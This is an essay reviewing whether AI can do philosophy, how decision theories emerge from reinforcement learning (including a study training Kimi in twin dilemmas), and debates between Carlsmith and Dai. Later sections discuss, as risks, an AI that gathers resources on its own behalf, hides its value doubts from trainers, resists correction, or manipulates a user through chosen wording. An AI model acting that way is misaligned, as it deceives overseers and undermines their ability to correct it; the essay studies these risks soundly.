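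Other readers think philosophy is harder almost by definition, because questions leave the subject once people know how to answer them. By that definition, an AI could settle many philosophical questions and still be bad at philosophy, so it is more useful to ask about particular questions. When a reader pressed Dai for examples in 2026, he described an AI that must quickly make many consequential choices, such as which alliances to join, how to bargain, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself. The AI can't just ask its user, who may be no better at such questions, and it can't yet predict what the user would conclude after long thought.

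### Reasons to expect competence

The most detailed optimistic case is *Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The blogger estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if they can't, AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

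The first reason is that people do philosophy mostly by thinking. Biologists with a million brilliant AI assistants would still have to wait for cells to grow, but philosophers can work on Newcomb's problem without experiments. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this is a reason to expect progress to be fast if there is any, and that it doesn't show AIs will be good at philosophy. The same fact worries Dai, because it also means that experiments don't correct philosophers' mistakes.

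The second reason is that humans already know many things they can't check. Bentham's Bulldog is sure that stars beyond the visible universe still exist, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. People gained this ability as a by-product of evolution. AI developers will deliberately aim for something close to philosophical competence, so they should be able to produce more of it.

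That argument works well for the leprechaun, because everyone agrees about him and a system that learns from people will agree too, but it works less well for disputed questions. One of the essay's examples of knowledge is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. The problem is to decide how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is 1/3 and invites readers who disagree to substitute an example of their own. Someone equally sure that the answer is 1/2 could make the same argument, and at least one of them would be wrong. Developers are also less free to aim at competence than the argument implies, because in practice they have to aim at something they can measure, such as philosophers' ratings.

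Some knowledge may be available only to conscious beings, so a machine that has never felt pain might not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad, because they pick up human intuitions from human writing. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. The first reply is weak on this point, since a system could learn what people write about pain without understanding why they write it. The second requires a way to tell which AIs are conscious, and how to do that is itself a disputed philosophical question.

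The third reason is that a world with very capable AI will have an enormous amount of intelligent labour for designing better methods. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this could be circular, because designing a reliable method for questions whose answers can't be checked might require already being able to answer some of them.

In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed related doubts, including whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. The interview also covered "illegible problems", meaning crucial problems that almost nobody has noticed. These are a difficulty for any plan that relies on people to judge AI's work. For example, a philosopher grading an AI's essay cannot mark it down for missing a problem she has never thought of.

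### Ladders and contests

Bentham's Bulldog considers several ways to get good AI philosophers. The least ambitious is to keep improving systems like today's until they argue better than the best human philosophers. Such systems would be sensible advisers, but they would probably disagree about the big questions, as the best human philosophers do. Another possibility is that any sufficiently intelligent system will be good at philosophy without special effort. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure about this, because careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent and leave its bad intuitions in place, which was also Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium.

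A more deliberate plan is to train AIs to do better philosophy over successive generations. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could grade the first generation on the quality of its reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with its conclusions. Developers would train the AIs on these grades until the AIs surpassed their graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

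Each round of grading has to preserve the standard. If each has a 95% chance of rewarding better reasoning and a 5% chance of rewarding something that only resembles it, the chance of ten rounds without a mistake is about 60%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviews guests for Forethought's podcast, doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Another concern raised on the podcast is that graders will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so make a mediocre view permanent. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that the ideal follower of Kant is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the process would produce excellent philosophers of both kinds and give no reason to prefer either.

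Recognising good philosophy may not always be easier than producing it. One reader gave the example of chess. To confirm that a move is the best one, you have to know how good the alternatives are, which is about as hard as finding the best move yourself. Judging a philosophical argument may be similar, if Dai is right that the objections and replies have no fixed end. Someone replied that a conclusion people could confirm only by trying everything would hardly be useful knowledge, since nobody could build on it. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think that answers to the foundational questions are any easier to confirm.

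Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the consequences of advanced AI, suggested a contest instead. Developers would build several very capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One AI might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and problems in mathematics and physics, then put the philosophical questions to the winner. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

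The contest would expose some bad habits, such as overconfidence or a failure to consider alternatives, and those habits presumably do harm in philosophy too. But suppose two of the AIs differ only in whether they start out thinking that chickens matter morally. Both can predict the price of eggs and the behaviour of hens equally well, so they tie on every checkable question. The contest selects among ways of learning from evidence, but the foundation director, who had to choose between sparing chickens and preventing malaria deaths, needed to know which starting point was right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right starting intuitions may be essential in ethics, and hopes that training will produce them or that mixing several winning AIs will cancel out their individual faults.

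Some people have tried to supply the missing method directly. AI Impacts published a prize-winning entry from a 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, in which Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, gives a mathematical version of the idea that philosophers find good ways to divide up a subject. Take many small patches of a spinning gear. If you know how one patch moves and what it is made of, you can predict a lot about the others. But once you know the gear's speed and material, studying one patch helps you very little with the rest. Write L_i for the facts about one patch and H for the facts about the whole gear. A good choice of H makes

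P(L_i | H, all the other patches) ≈ P(L_i | H)

Ruthenis treats the search for H as philosophical reasoning, and calculation with a known H as ordinary science or engineering. He takes continued disagreement about H as a sign that nobody has found the right one. He also argues that human-level AI would be able to reason philosophically.

This gives a computer something definite to search for, and it may describe how people arrived at concepts such as "molecule". It is much less useful for questions about values. Knowing whether insects matter morally would not help anyone predict one insect's behaviour from another's, so the test can't favour either answer. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* proposes the more modest approach of starting with what language models can already do reliably, which is to repeat language tasks of medium difficulty many thousands of times. For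 example, a model could sort the objections in ten thousand papers on free will, and philosophers could check a sample of the results by hand.

### What tests have measured

The best-known early test, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), measured imitation. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The researchers had expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80% of the time. The 25 experts were right 51% of the time, and on two questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The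 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well.

This test had a known right answer because Dennett had written one of the five replies. But a model could do well on it by reproducing his vocabulary and opinions, including any mistaken ones. The test therefore measured knowledge of one philosopher's positions and style, and the experts judged authorship, not whether an argument was good.

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues tested models from several companies on their knowledge of decision theory and, separately, on their opinions about it in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). The knowledge questions have answers that decision theorists of all persuasions accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The opinion questions ask what to do in cases where the theorists disagree. Opinions varied a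 great deal between models, and models that did better on the knowledge questions tended to lean more towards evidential decision theory.

Most of the human specialists in the PhilPapers survey take two boxes, while the more capable models lean towards one. A one-boxer may take the models' leaning to mean that more capable reasoners are more likely to see that one box is right. But if skill at decision theory led both people and machines to the truth, the most skilled of each should not favour opposite answers. The models' leaning could have come from the text they learned from or from how companies trained them to behave. The researchers could mark the first kind of question, which measured knowledge of positions, against their own answer key, but nobody could mark the attitudes measured by the second kind right or wrong.

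In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a column in the New York Times. These ratings show how the advice struck ordinary readers, who may prefer a clear and sympathetic answer even when another answer is better.

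All three studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The evidence on more recent systems comes from philosophers' impressions. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers but above those of most undergraduates. This rating concerns the quality of argument, which is closer to what matters, but it is one person's opinion, formed without a blind comparison.

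None of this measures progress on open questions, whereas the mathematics release did, because many of its problems had no known solution. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model came up with new ideas in mathematics. Dai had thought there were too few examples to teach a machine to do that in philosophy.

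Schwitzgebel suggested in 2023 that AI could contribute to philosophy without being reliable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, made brilliant moves that no person would have considered. An AI philosopher might similarly write texts that are often foolish but occasionally contain an idea no human would have had. Philosophers could recognise such an idea as new and worth discussing without knowing whether it was true, so this kind of success is easier to test for. These ideas would give philosophers more positions to argue about, but philosophers would still have to choose between those positions.

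### Why a convincing answer is weak evidence

People will often have to judge an AI's conclusion only by how convincing its argument is. How strongly a convincing argument supports the conclusion depends on how well the AI can argue for false ones. Suppose you think a philosophical claim is as likely to be true as false, and a mediocre writer argues for it. He can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. If he convinces you, then by Bayes' rule your probability that the claim is true should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

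Now suppose the writer is an AI that can make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones. Its argument is more impressive, but it raises the probability you assign to the claim only from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. As a system gets better at arguing for any claim, true or false, being convinced by it becomes almost worthless as evidence that the claim is true.

A machine-checked proof is different because false statements almost never pass the check. Suppose a system finds acceptable proofs for only 40% of true statements, and errors in the checking let through one false statement in 10,000. A statement that had a 50% chance of being true beforehand is then more than 99.9% likely to be true once it passes. This is why a mathematician can reasonably rely on a proof she can't follow.

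Readers of AI philosophy can partly protect themselves by asking the same system for its best argument on the other side. If both arguments are equally convincing, readers should keep roughly the view they started with. This is harder when the arguments are too difficult for any person to follow. People might then have to accept a philosophical conclusion because several AIs agreed on it, despite Dai's warning about errors that all the models share.

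## Designing AI agents while the foundations are open, 2025–2026

An AI system that can argue both sides of Newcomb's problem still has to choose when it faces a similar case in practice, and its training may already have determined what it will choose. Its developers may never have thought about the question, like the programmer who gave her betting program a prior by setting every starting number equal.

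### Decision theories that nobody chose

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. In 2021, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, examined what happens when rewards depend on both the action the system takes and its policy, meaning how often it takes each action. Self-driving cars are a realistic example. Careful driving may look best in a trial where other drivers don't know what to expect. Once other drivers learn that these cars always give way, they cut in front, and the careful cars take much longer to arrive.

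The learners in this study keep an estimate of what each act earns and usually take the act with the highest estimate. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 points and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how often the learner takes one box, and fills the closed box equally often. Suppose the learner takes one box in 90% of rounds. The closed box is then full in 90% of rounds, whichever act the learner happens to take, so the averages are:

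- one box: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- two boxes: 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14

The learner therefore takes both boxes more often. The closed box is then full less often, but at every stage taking both still earns 5 points more than taking one. The learner ends up always taking both and earning 5 points a round, when always taking one would have earned 10.

Bell and colleagues proved that any such learner can settle only on a policy whose acts are all the best available given that it follows that policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it never stops trying every act. Philosophers call such policies ratifiable and disagree about whether rationality requires them. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a developer who has never heard of causal decision theory can build a system that acts on it.

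Sometimes the learner can't settle on a policy. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will be in, and your best policy is to toss a coin. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it keeps switching between them.

Small details of the set-up can reverse the result for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees the particular act, and the learner can't surprise it by randomising, rounds in which the learner takes one box pay better, and the learner finds this out. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone who has read a system's code may know its probabilities without knowing what it will do next.

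A learner that stops experimenting early could also keep taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. But developers have good reasons to make a system experiment. *Language models can be utility maximising agents* describes an agent that takes five dollars because it wrongly predicts that taking ten would be worse. It never takes the ten, so it never discovers the mistake. The standard remedy is to have the system sometimes act at random during training, which in Newcomb-like problems tends to produce roughly the behavior that causal decision theory recommends.

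Many AI systems get their rewards from an overseer who judges their actions. Oesterheld (2019) points out that two decision theories guide such a system: the one it uses to choose the action it expects to score best, and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. The situation determines which theory the system's behaviour follows, so developers who consider only one may get behaviour that follows the other.

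### What happened to Kimi

Bell and colleagues studied simple learners, which learn differently from language models. But language models may well face choices of this kind, since companies run many copies of the same model and the copies may have to deal with each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions.

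*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tested whether training a model in a twin prisoner's dilemma changes its views as well as its behaviour. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had to choose whether to cooperate with a copy of itself, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, since Kimi's choice doesn't affect its copy's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, since the copy will probably do the same.

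The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator then meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 24/15 = 1.6. The average of all 16 scores is 0.75. Training made above-average answers more likely, so it favoured defection. It would continue to do so until all 16 answers defected, even though each would then score 0, compared with 1 if all 16 cooperated.

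After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 questions about what to do or think in Newcomb-like cases, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. The training had not included these abstract questions.

One reader who favours theories like updateless decision theory thought those theories should probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. The reader suggested that Kimi moved towards causal theory partly because people associate it with defecting. If so, Kimi may have learned to defect first and then picked up the opinions that usually go with defecting.

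Another result suggests that Kimi's new view was shallow. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, the forum where Dai and Yudkowsky published much of their work on decision theory, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. It usually concluded that LessWrong was right to consider cooperation rational. After training, Kimi's verdict on cooperation therefore depended on who was named in the question as recommending it.

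The researchers stress that they showed only that such an effect is possible. They made the environment as simple as they could, and companies are unlikely to train models on bare twin dilemmas. More realistic training might have a much weaker effect, and developers might easily undo it. Nobody yet knows how large the effect is in commercial models.

Those models' present opinions may also reflect their training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory, 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal check in which all the models took one box in Newcomb's problem. It lists as one possible reason that their training text made one-boxing look like the right answer.

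Some test questions also measure more than one thing. One asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her system will learn to act more in line with causal decision theory than with evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as favoring causal decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes that the answer also depends on other things, such as what one thinks an assistant has to report.

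### Choosing on purpose

Developers who know about these effects can try to choose a decision theory deliberately. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that compares whole policies instead of single acts. With 1 point in the open box and 10 in the closed one, it takes only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is when that policy earns more on average. They told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They claim that, unlike an evidential agent, it one-boxes for the correct reason. A two-boxer would answer that the researchers settled the question themselves by having the agent compare policies.

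With the same agent, designers can avoid choosing some priors. Where they have no basis for a probability, the agent assumes the worst of the possibilities they allow, like the people in Ellsberg's example. Aryal and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. In "risky" worlds, the player also occasionally loses 1,000 points on the better machine. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were did about 610 points worse than the best possible policy in the median run. The cautious agent did about 10 points worse. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious agent did about 40 points worse, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

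So caution protected against risk with little loss in one setting but was wasteful in the other. To decide whether to use it, a designer needs some idea of how likely the risky worlds are, which is the prior she hoped to avoid specifying.

Designers can also teach a rule directly. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Microsoft researchers asked models for the probabilities of various outcomes, then trained them to keep those probabilities and pick the act with the highest expected utility. What the models learned often carried over to subjects and wordings they had not practised on. With further training, they learned to recognise when they lacked the information to choose. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to install a decision rule, but a model that keeps bad probabilities will be consistently wrong. Expected utility also leaves Newcomb's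 problem open, and as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes, developers still have no agreed theory to install.

### Stretching concepts to new cases

Values raise a similar problem, because a system has to apply words like "honest" and "harmless" to situations its trainers did not have in mind. In January 2026 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy matters most for AI when a system has to extend concepts in this way. Philosophers use reflective equilibrium to extend a concept from familiar cases, where people apply it confidently, to unfamiliar ones. Like Dai, Carlsmith compares this to distributional shift.

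Carlsmith thinks advanced AIs need both the capability to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it when it matters. He expects the capability to come eventually, since an AI better than people at everything will be better at this too, though perhaps not soon enough for the systems that help with safety research. He worries more about disposition, because an AI could know exactly how people would extend the idea of honesty to a new case and still extend it differently.

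He says "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. For example, our moral practices may not determine whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of refining those practices may lead to different answers. People can still care a great deal that the refinement follows their own method, even though they couldn't describe that method. On this view, teaching an AI ethics is more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

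This target is sensible for someone who doubts that there are moral facts, but it isn't very definite. Carlsmith himself argued in 2021 that different ways of reflecting can leave the same person with different values. He accepts that different people may also endorse different philosophy, and treats choosing between them as part of the general question of whose wishes an AI should serve. One reader pointed out that "human-like" covers a wide range, since humans also produced the Aztec worldview.

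### What can wait

Carlsmith agrees with Dai's 2019 argument that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right. But he doesn't conclude that anyone has to solve ethics or metaphilosophy before building advanced AI. People have never known the whole path ahead, and he thinks they need only take the next few steps well.

He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and help civilisation think, rather than AIs that people would trust to rule the universe. An instruction-following AI's concepts don't have to hold up under unlimited optimisation. Yudkowsky warned that a machine maximising paperclip production would end up making strange objects that it counts as paperclips but we don't. An AI that tries to be honest, without trying to maximise honesty, has less reason to seek out such borderline cases.

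It also takes no subtle philosophy to see that developers don't want their AI to do the worst things it could, such as killing everyone or escaping from their computers. In many other cases, the AI can ask. People often get philosophical questions wrong, but these mistakes are catastrophic only when they put us permanently on the wrong path.

Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, because the features that make it doubtful also take away much of what she values in living things. This is less reassuring for suffering. Doubt about whether digital minds can feel pain may come from our ignorance about them, and the pain, if there is any, could be as bad as ours and affect an enormous number of minds. To put off the question safely, people would have to avoid creating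 such minds in large numbers, which already requires deciding how to act under that doubt.

### When the wording decides the answer

Carlsmith's main example of a question that can't wait is what counts as manipulation. He thinks people care a great deal about not being manipulated, and that a world in which AIs systematically manipulated them could be a catastrophe. Yet philosophers don't have a good account of manipulation beyond obvious cases like brainwashing. An advanced AI would also be far better at predicting how people react than any parent, teacher or advertiser has been.

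Suppose an AI is helping Nadia stop smoking. It has worked out that if it sends her a photo of her daughter whenever a craving starts, she will almost always resist. It isn't sure whether this would be manipulative, so it decides to ask her. It knows she will say yes if it offers to remind her of her reasons for quitting when quitting is hardest, and no if it offers to use her daughter to make her feel guilty when she is weakest. Both descriptions are accurate, but the AI has to choose some wording to ask her at all, and its choice will determine her answer.

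The AI could give her both descriptions, but her answer may depend on which comes first. It could explain the whole difficulty, including its two predictions, but that explanation is a third wording, and her answer to it is also predictable. Tossing a coin to pick the wording would stop the AI from steering her, but chance would then determine her answer. The safest rule is to go ahead only if she would agree under every accurate description. Almost any offer of help sounds sinister under some accurate description, though, so an AI that followed this rule would do very little. To do more, it has to judge which descriptions are fair, and that is close to what it wanted to ask her about.

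Human friends choose their words too, but we don't usually blame them, because they can't predict our answers nearly as well. Carlsmith also says an AI may be unable to ask because there isn't time or because the situation is too complicated for anyone to follow.

Some answers stay the same however the AI words the question. Nadia, for example, would refuse to be threatened and would accept a list of local clinics. An AI can learn a lot from such stable answers. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that wording sways even professional philosophers, so the answers that change with wording may include some important ones.

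Carlsmith would generally first build AIs that don't go rogue and then have them help with subtler philosophy, such as how to govern the settlement of space. Manipulation has to be addressed earlier, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. As exceptions, he also mentions honesty, and decision theory in conflicts and negotiations, where a mistake might do lasting harm before anyone could correct it.

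### Research, and Dai's reply

Carlsmith thinks people can start working on this now. Developers could collect examples of good philosophical reasoning, especially by people applying a principle to a new situation they actually faced, since most academic papers contain more general arguments. They could train AIs in related skills, such as careful forecasting and legal analysis. The best human judges could grade philosophy they couldn't have written, and AIs could help people grade work that is harder still. Researchers could also let models reflect on their own principles in a secure setting and see what conclusions they reach, or examine a model's internal workings to check whether it reasons in a way they trust.

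He admits that philosophy may be harder to grade than other work that people can't check by experiment. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2040, but people can test the forecaster on shorter-term questions, and ethics has no equivalent test. The experiments on reflection would still be useful, though they wouldn't show which ethical view is right. Suppose a hundred copies of a model start from the same principles and read the same arguments in different orders. If they all reach the same view of manipulation, developers learn that the order doesn't matter much for that model. If they reach ten different views, developers learn that the model's conclusions are unstable, which an essay by a single copy would not have shown.

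Dai welcomed the essay but replied on LessWrong that it gave too little weight to difficulties he had described earlier. He asked what would happen if AIs overtook people in most areas while their philosophy lagged behind or was distorted, since by then it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy, understand how dangerous that is and support a pause. He expects AIs to lack this strategic judgment too, but thinks it may be easier to give them than philosophical competence.

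Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI that is better than people at nearly everything could be bad at philosophy. Carlsmith's argument for AI's philosophical capability mostly assumes an AI that is better at everything, and the argument is hard to dispute for such an AI. Dai worries about the systems that come before it. Carlsmith partly agrees, because he says developers may need philosophical skill sooner than it would arrive by itself.

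### Unsure of its values, loyal to people

Dai has also argued that developers may not be able to get both things Carlsmith wants. Metaethics is unsolved, so a competent reasoner today should be unsure what values are, and some of the views still in contention give an AI reasons not to serve people. If there are moral facts that bind every reasoner, an AI should presumably follow them over people's wishes when the two conflict. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach on reflection, an AI's may not match anyone else's. An AI that takes either view seriously can't be certain that doing what humans want is right.

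Dai thinks that a wise human in this position would gather resources, avoid possible moral disasters and wait until moral philosophy was better developed. A wise AI might do the same on its own behalf. Training that punishes any sign of this could distort the AI's philosophy. The AI might become a firm anti-realist, because that view raises the fewest doubts about serving people. It might say it is uncertain about values in general but never doubt its own. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. An AI that lets people correct it has a similar problem if it can see that their corrections are sometimes badly mistaken.

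The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. Dai thinks they currently can, and Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that other things matter more, and begins to deceive people. An AI that averaged over moral theories by expected choiceworthiness could act against its users because of an improbable theory with high enough stakes.

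Still, being unsure of one's values isn't in itself a reason to seek power. A new surgeon with doubts about medical ethics has good reason to let colleagues check her work, because she could be wrong. An AI that is unsure of its values has the same reason to let people correct it, at least while its mistakes could be irreversible. But this reason gets weaker as the AI becomes a better judge than the people correcting it, which is the situation Dai has in mind.

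One reader suggested dividing the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, another would plan on behalf of particular people or institutions, and others would only follow instructions. The research system would then have no loyalty for philosophical doubts to undermine. The reader wasn't sure whether the conflict would return in another form. It might, because the planning system is supposed to use the research, and it would have to respond somehow if the research concluded that the people or institutions it plans for were in the wrong.

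Researchers could test parts of Dai's claim by asking a model about moral realism in general, its implications for humans and its implications for the model itself. They could ask these questions before and after the training that makes the model follow instructions. If only the answers about itself changed, that would look like the selective doubt Dai predicts. Kimi's two answers about cooperating with a copy show that training can leave a model with this kind of inconsistency. Detecting an AI that hid its doubts would be much harder, because it would give the answers the researchers hoped for.

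### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the true metaethics gives them, without saying which metaethics is true. It asks Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual ones, but to keep to conventional behaviour by default when it acts. If Claude's reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The constitution also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, whatever its other values seem to recommend.

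This separates what the model may conclude from what it may do, which protects against arguments that are persuasive but wrong. The drawback is that in a society that accepted slavery, an AI with such instructions would have distrusted its own arguments against slavery, though it could still have presented them to people. The trade-off seems reasonable for now, but it doesn't remove Dai's conflict, because a model that follows the constitution may sometimes have to act against its own best judgment about what is right.

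The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies less on the model's own ethics. Under it, the model should pursue only the goals that its instructions entail and shouldn't appoint itself an enforcer of morality. The model therefore has fewer moral conclusions to act on, and more of the moral questions are left to whoever writes the instructions.

### Designs that don't depend on metaethics

Dai advises people who design such systems to follow a rule from cryptography, that nobody should rely on a code they invented themselves. He objects when people are so confident in a metaethical theory that they build something highly consequential on it, though he doesn't mind them inventing theories. He wants designers, if they can, to find schemes that don't depend on a disputed view, and to explain why the outcome would be at least acceptable under each view people now hold. If they can't, he wants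 them to tell their employers, governments and the public that the problem is unsolved, and to support a pause.

The comparison with cryptography is only partly apt. Cryptographers trust a code after many capable people have tried and failed to break it, and when somebody does break one, the decrypted message proves it. Philosophers can attack a theory of metaethics for a century without such a decisive result. The advice not to bet everything on one's own theory is still good, and perhaps more important here, because a designer whose theory is wrong can't expect to find out.

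A scheme meant to be neutral between metaethical views is hard to check under each of them, because the views disagree about what counts as acceptable. An AI that does what its users would want on reflection may satisfy a relativist, but, like Yudkowsky's proposal, it offers nothing to a realist who thinks people could reflect perfectly and still be wrong. An error theorist, who thinks no outcome is really better than another, can't say whether any scheme is acceptable.

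The check works better for a more modest scheme, in which an AI avoids irreversible acts, lets people correct it and leaves the large questions open. Most realists can accept this for a while because people may yet find the facts. Relativists and people who think values come from reflection can too. The scheme still isn't fully neutral. Someone who is sure that chickens matter won't regard delay as a safe default, because every year of waiting is another year of factory farming. But a scheme is much easier to defend under many views for ten years than for all time. In practice, this brings Dai's advice close to Carlsmith's.

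Someone then has to decide when and how to correct the AI. One commenter on LessWrong worried that public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones. The commenter suggested raising living standards everywhere, testing people around the world for philosophical talent and giving those who did best a protected place to think. To keep these thinkers honest, one could set up 20 such groups, act on the conclusions of only one, chosen at random, and wait 30 years before doing so.

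The random choice would make it harder to bribe or threaten the groups, because nobody would know which one mattered. The test is the weak point, because the commenter would validate it by checking that it ranks known philosophers in the same order as independent assessors do, so the winners would be good at whatever those assessors already admire. Another commenter objected that the plan would be unpopular and open to corruption, and that any system people use to control a correctable AI must itself be trustworthy.
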